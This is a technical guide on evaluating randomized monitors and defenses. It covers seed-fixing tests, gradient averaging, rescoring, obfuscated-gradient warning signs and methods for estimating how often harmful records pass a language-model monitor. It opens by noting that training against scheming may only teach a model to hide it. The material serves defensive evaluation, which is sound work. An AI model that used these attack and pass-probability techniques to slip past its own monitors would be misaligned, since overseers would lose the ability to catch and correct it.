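A high pass probability can also mean either that training has removed a model's scheming or that it has only taught the model to conceal it better. Storf and colleagues warn that training against scheming may have either effect, citing two 2025 papers, by Baker and colleagues and by Schoen and colleagues. Both outcomes earn the same reward, and adding noise to that reward doesn't favor the honest one. A second monitor whose verdicts never enter the reward could help tell them apart, but only if it catches what the first one misses, which is hard to guarantee given the correlations between current models.

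## How to test whether the randomness matters

A randomized monitor can score well in a test because few inputs get past it, or because the attack failed to find the ones that do. Distinguishing these cases takes several tests, run in order because each relies on an attack that worked in the previous one. Many of these tests come from the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn that the list is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that a completely ineffective defense could probably satisfy all of it.

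### Fix the seed first

The tester first fixes the monitor's random seed and uses the same seed for the attack and the scoring. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason. Carlini and colleagues say the attack is probably at fault. The tester should repair it before going on, for example by computing exact gradients or by doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. If the repaired attack also fails, the monitor may be robust for a reason unrelated to its random draws, such as training on attack images.

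If the attack succeeds, the tester has a working attack, but so far only against a monitor whose seed the attacker knows.

### Restore the randomness by degrees

Carlini and colleagues then recommend slowly turning the randomness back on and checking that attacks succeed less often. One way to do this is to let the monitor choose among k seeds that the attacker knows, and gradually raise k. The attacker can compute the exact average gradient with k backward passes.

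An attack that fools the monitor on a share s of inputs under one known seed can always target one of the k seeds, so it should succeed at least s/k of the time when the seed is secret. An attack that does worse is faulty. If success stays far above s/k as k grows, the same inputs work under many seeds, and keeping the seed secret helps little. If success stays close to s/k, either few inputs work under several seeds or the attack fails to find them, as adaptive PGD did on mixtures of classifiers.

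Lucas and colleagues ran a version of this test on the diffusion purifier DiffPure, making it cycle through a fixed list of seeds. Robust accuracy was 67 percent with one seed, 83 percent with two and 88 percent with three. The fully random version also reached 88 percent. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising.

The s/k check suggests that the attack was too weak to support that conclusion. With one seed, the purifier was wrong on 33 percent of attacked images. DiffPure also mislabels about 11 percent of unattacked images. An attack that targets only one seed should therefore leave accuracy at about 78 percent when there are two seeds and about 82 percent when there are three. The measured accuracies are 5 or 6 points higher, so the attack probably did worse than this crude strategy.

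### Raise the number of draws

Once the randomness is fully restored, the tester averages gradients over more draws until the attack's success rate stops rising. The number of draws needed varies widely. In *QShield* (2026), which attacks image classifiers that are partly quantum circuits, raising the draws per step from 10 to 30 changed the success rate by between −1.1 and +0.4 percentage points, so 10 were enough. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) builds attack images on a stand-in purifier and tries them on other defenses. Five draws worked much better than one, but ten worked only marginally better than five and took much longer.

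An attack's success rate can appear to level off, then rise again as more answers are averaged. When Dashtbani and colleagues attacked their widest random scaling, averaging 10 answers barely helped, but averaging 25 roughly doubled the success rate. The second result comes from a smaller set of images, but the jump is too large to ignore. A tester should keep adding answers well past the point where the success rate first looks flat.

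A true plateau shows only that noise no longer limits the attack. Averaging cannot remove a fixed error in the gradients, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* points out. The tester should therefore also try a transfer attack, which builds inputs against a similar undefended model and submits them to the monitor. Gradients from the undefended network finally broke stochastic activation pruning.

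### Compare with a deterministic version

Lucas and colleagues recommend testing a deterministic version of every randomized defense. They tested one for a purifier that adds noise to an image once and then refines it with an energy-based model. Fixed noise and fresh noise gave nearly identical robustness at four perturbation sizes, so the unpredictability of the noise added almost no robustness, at least against the attack they used.

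The two versions should use the same amount of computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag's random mixture of four networks was 3.4 points more robust than one network alone, which takes about as much computation. Comparing the mixture only with all four networks run together would miss this gain, because the full ensemble was at least as robust but takes four times the computation.

For a monitor, the false-alarm rates should match too, because noise can simply make a monitor stricter.

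### Score the final inputs again

Scoring should be separate from the attack. Suppose an input has a 5 percent chance of passing the monitor, and the attack checks the verdict at each of 100 steps. The chance of at least one pass is 99.4 percent, so a tester who stops at the first pass will almost always record a success for an input that the monitor usually flags.

Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the final images and scoring them later with fresh random draws. On their energy-based purifier, scoring took 27 seconds per image, while a full evaluation took 13 minutes. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3 to 58.3 percent with one draw per image, and from 55.0 to 58.3 percent with 50 draws. Sampling only 60 images also leaves a standard error of about 6 percentage points, however many draws the tester uses.

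Du and colleagues average the classifier's outputs over those 50 draws before taking a verdict, so their result doesn't show how likely a single attempt is to pass. Averaging suits a monitor that also averages. If a monitor acts on one draw, the tester should measure the share of draws that let the input pass.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews nine sources on robustness testing and lists eight assumptions they rely on without checking. One is that a single random draw is enough to evaluate a randomized defense. Talluri rates the risk as medium and recommends at least 50 draws, but did not test that number, since the experiments used ten models from *RobustBench*, which excludes randomized classifiers.

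Fifty draws are enough to estimate an average over many inputs but not to support a claim about rare failures. If an input passes on none of 50 draws, its pass probability could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly get through. Showing that a pass probability is below 0.1 percent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 draws with no passes.

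A report should state the success rate for one attempt and for N attempts, and say what counts as success over N. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes inputs that succeed at least once from inputs that succeed every time. An input with a 30 percent pass probability has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry freely. For an attacker who needs a reliable input, the relevant figure is the 0.2 percent chance that it passes all five times.

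### The five warning signs and a counterexample

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of obfuscated gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than attacks that take many steps.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation don't always succeed.
4. Random sampling finds inputs that fool the classifier where gradient attacks find none.
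5. Allowing larger perturbations doesn't raise the success rate.

Each of these signs should be impossible if the gradient attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but later designers often treated the absence of the signs as proof that a defense was sound.

Randomness also makes two of the signs less reliable. It interferes with black-box attacks, so the second sign may not appear even when the gradients are poor. The fourth sign can appear by chance. If a classifier errs on 0.1 percent of draws, 100,000 random samples will produce about 100 errors even if the classifier has no real weakness. Fixing the seed or scoring each hit again removes that problem.

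Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a defense that hides its gradients but shows none of the five signs (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*). The defense, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks. The researchers used attack images to train networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, then measured their accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

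| Perturbation limit | No noise | Noise, plain PGD | Noise, PGD averaging 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under plain PGD, the noise seems to add 5 to 10 points. Averaging the gradient over random draws of the noise (EOT) removes this gain and leaves the noisy network less robust than the noise-free one. The noise probably weakened the gradient without destroying it, so longer attacks and larger perturbations still helped and no warning sign appeared. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that the checklist may still miss some cases.

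### Subspace grid-sweep

With a deterministic version, a tester can also try a fine grid of changes along a few directions, since trying every permitted change to an image with 3,072 values is impossible. In their subspace grid-sweep, Lucas and colleagues chose between one and six perpendicular directions and tested every grid point within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. With nine values in each of six directions, the grid has at most 531,441 points. The researchers also tried an equal number of random points and ran PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds images that fool the classifier and PGD misses them, the gradients are not guiding PGD to weaknesses that exist.

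They tried this on an undefended network and on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defense that keeps only a network's largest activations and was already known to obfuscate gradients. The table shows the vulnerable images each method found as a percentage of those found by any method.

| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
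| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image on the undefended network, but on the defended network it still missed 9 percent of them with 20 starts. The gap between the grid search and PGD was largest in six dimensions, where the grid found every vulnerable image and PGD with 20 starts found 83 percent. The gap may be even larger in the full space.

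The sweep can expose hidden gradients but can't show that a defense is robust, because it tests only six directions, a tiny part of the space. If the monitor is randomized, the test also needs a fixed seed, or errors that occur by chance will look like real findings.

### A randomized defense from 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents an image classifier built from oscillators that influence one another over several rounds. The oscillators start in random states, so the classifier's answers can vary. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. On CIFAR-10 it labels 86.81 percent of clean images correctly. Its main robust accuracy is 76.63 percent under a version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers, with 20 draws per step and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

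| Test | What they ran | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | Nothing on the main model | – |
| Randomness by degrees | Nothing | – |
| More draws | No sweep, but 5 draws in PGD and 20 in AutoAttack | 76.10%, 76.63% |
| More steps | PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps | 79.80%, 77.90%, 76.51%, 76.10% |
| Deterministic version | A separately trained network without random states | 76.81% |
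| Black-box search | Square attack | 81.81% |
| Transfer attack | Images built against an ordinary network | 70.59% |
| Fresh scoring and N attempts | Nothing | – |

The second warning sign is that the transfer attack, which needs no access to the defended network, did better than the white-box attack. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their figure. They also argue that the Square attack's poor result is what one would expect if the gradients are informative, but this is weak evidence because randomness hampers Square too.

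Without the predictive training, the same oscillator network scored lower under the white-box attack (64.98 percent) than under transfer (67.05 percent), which is the normal order. The predictive training therefore added 11.65 points under the white-box attack but only about 3.5 under transfer. Some of the gain looks real, and some may come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker.

The random starting states seem to matter little, since the deterministic network did about as well, though its training settings differed slightly. The deterministic network would also be the easiest to test properly, because a tester could attack it with exact gradients, run the grid-sweep, and use the standard version of AutoAttack, which has four attacks instead of the two in the version for randomized defenses.

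### Testing a language-model monitor

A tester often has no gradients for a language-model monitor, especially if another company hosts it. Most of the procedure still works on saved records. The tester collects harmful records, runs the monitor many times on each one, and estimates the probability that it passes.

The records that look worst need a second round of scoring. Suppose 1,000 records all have a 10 percent pass probability and the tester scores each 20 times. The record with the most passes will typically have about seven, an apparent pass rate of 35 percent. If the tester scores that record again and uses only the new results, the estimate will typically fall to about 10 percent.

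Instead of averaging gradients, the tester can search for the monitor's weak spots twice, once using a single verdict per record and once using the average of many verdicts on each record. If the second search finds records with much higher pass probabilities, the noise was hiding them.

Logging the seeds lets the tester repeat a surprising result. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, calculates the seed of every episode from one experiment seed:

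episode seed = (experiment seed × 10,007 + episode number) mod 2³¹

If a public formula derives every seed from one logged number, the tester can replay the whole experiment from that number. A live monitor needs a secret key instead, because an attacker could use a public formula to predict the seeds. On hosted models, rounding can vary between runs even with the same seed, so the tester should also save the verdicts.

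The choice of evaluator, human or automatic, can change the result as much as the randomness does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 100, 80 and 50 percent according to three automatic evaluators, and about 42 percent according to manual inspection. Repetition magnifies an evaluator's mistakes, because one that wrongly reports success on 1 percent of answers has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers.

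*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test, reporting results per attempt and cumulatively with confidence intervals, and stating what happens after an early success. It also notes that near-identical attempts, independent variations and adaptive attacks give different cumulative curves.

The average pass probability alone isn't enough to estimate an attacker's success over a whole campaign. Repeated attempts help a lot if every record passes occasionally, but not at all if a few records always pass and the rest never do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore models how pass probabilities vary between requests.

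It also covers traffic that is mostly harmless. If a share h of records is harmful, each one is a new and independent attempt, and the average pass probability is θ, the chance that at least one harmful record passes among N is

1 − (1 − hθ)ᴺ

With one harmful record in 1,000 and a θ of 10 percent, that is about 63 percent over 10,000 records.

### Reading the results

In this table, "real" means the random draws themselves lower the worst-case pass probability. Without a proof, a "real" result is provisional, because a better attack may overturn it.

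| Pattern of results | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attack fails even with a fixed seed | Undecided | The attack may be faulty, or the protection may not come from randomness |
| The attack works with a fixed seed and fails with random draws, and the tester has not averaged | Undecided | Noise may be spoiling the gradients |
| With more draws or better gradients, success returns to nearly the fixed-seed level, and the inputs pass on most fresh draws | Hidden gradients | The same inputs work under most seeds |
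| Transfer, black-box or random search does better than the white-box attack, even after fresh scoring | Hidden gradients, at least in part | The white-box attack is missing inputs that exist |
| None of the five warning signs appears, and the tester has not averaged | Undecided | Parametric Noise Injection gave this result |
| Success levels off as draws increase, and the tester has tried no other kind of attack | Undecided | Averaging doesn't remove a fixed error in the gradients |
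| Success stays low under several kinds of well-tuned attack, and a deterministic version with equal computation and false alarms does worse | Real, for a single attempt | Secret draws are the likeliest remaining explanation |
| Success stays equally low for the deterministic version | Undecided | Any protection comes from another part of the design, or the attacks fail on both versions |
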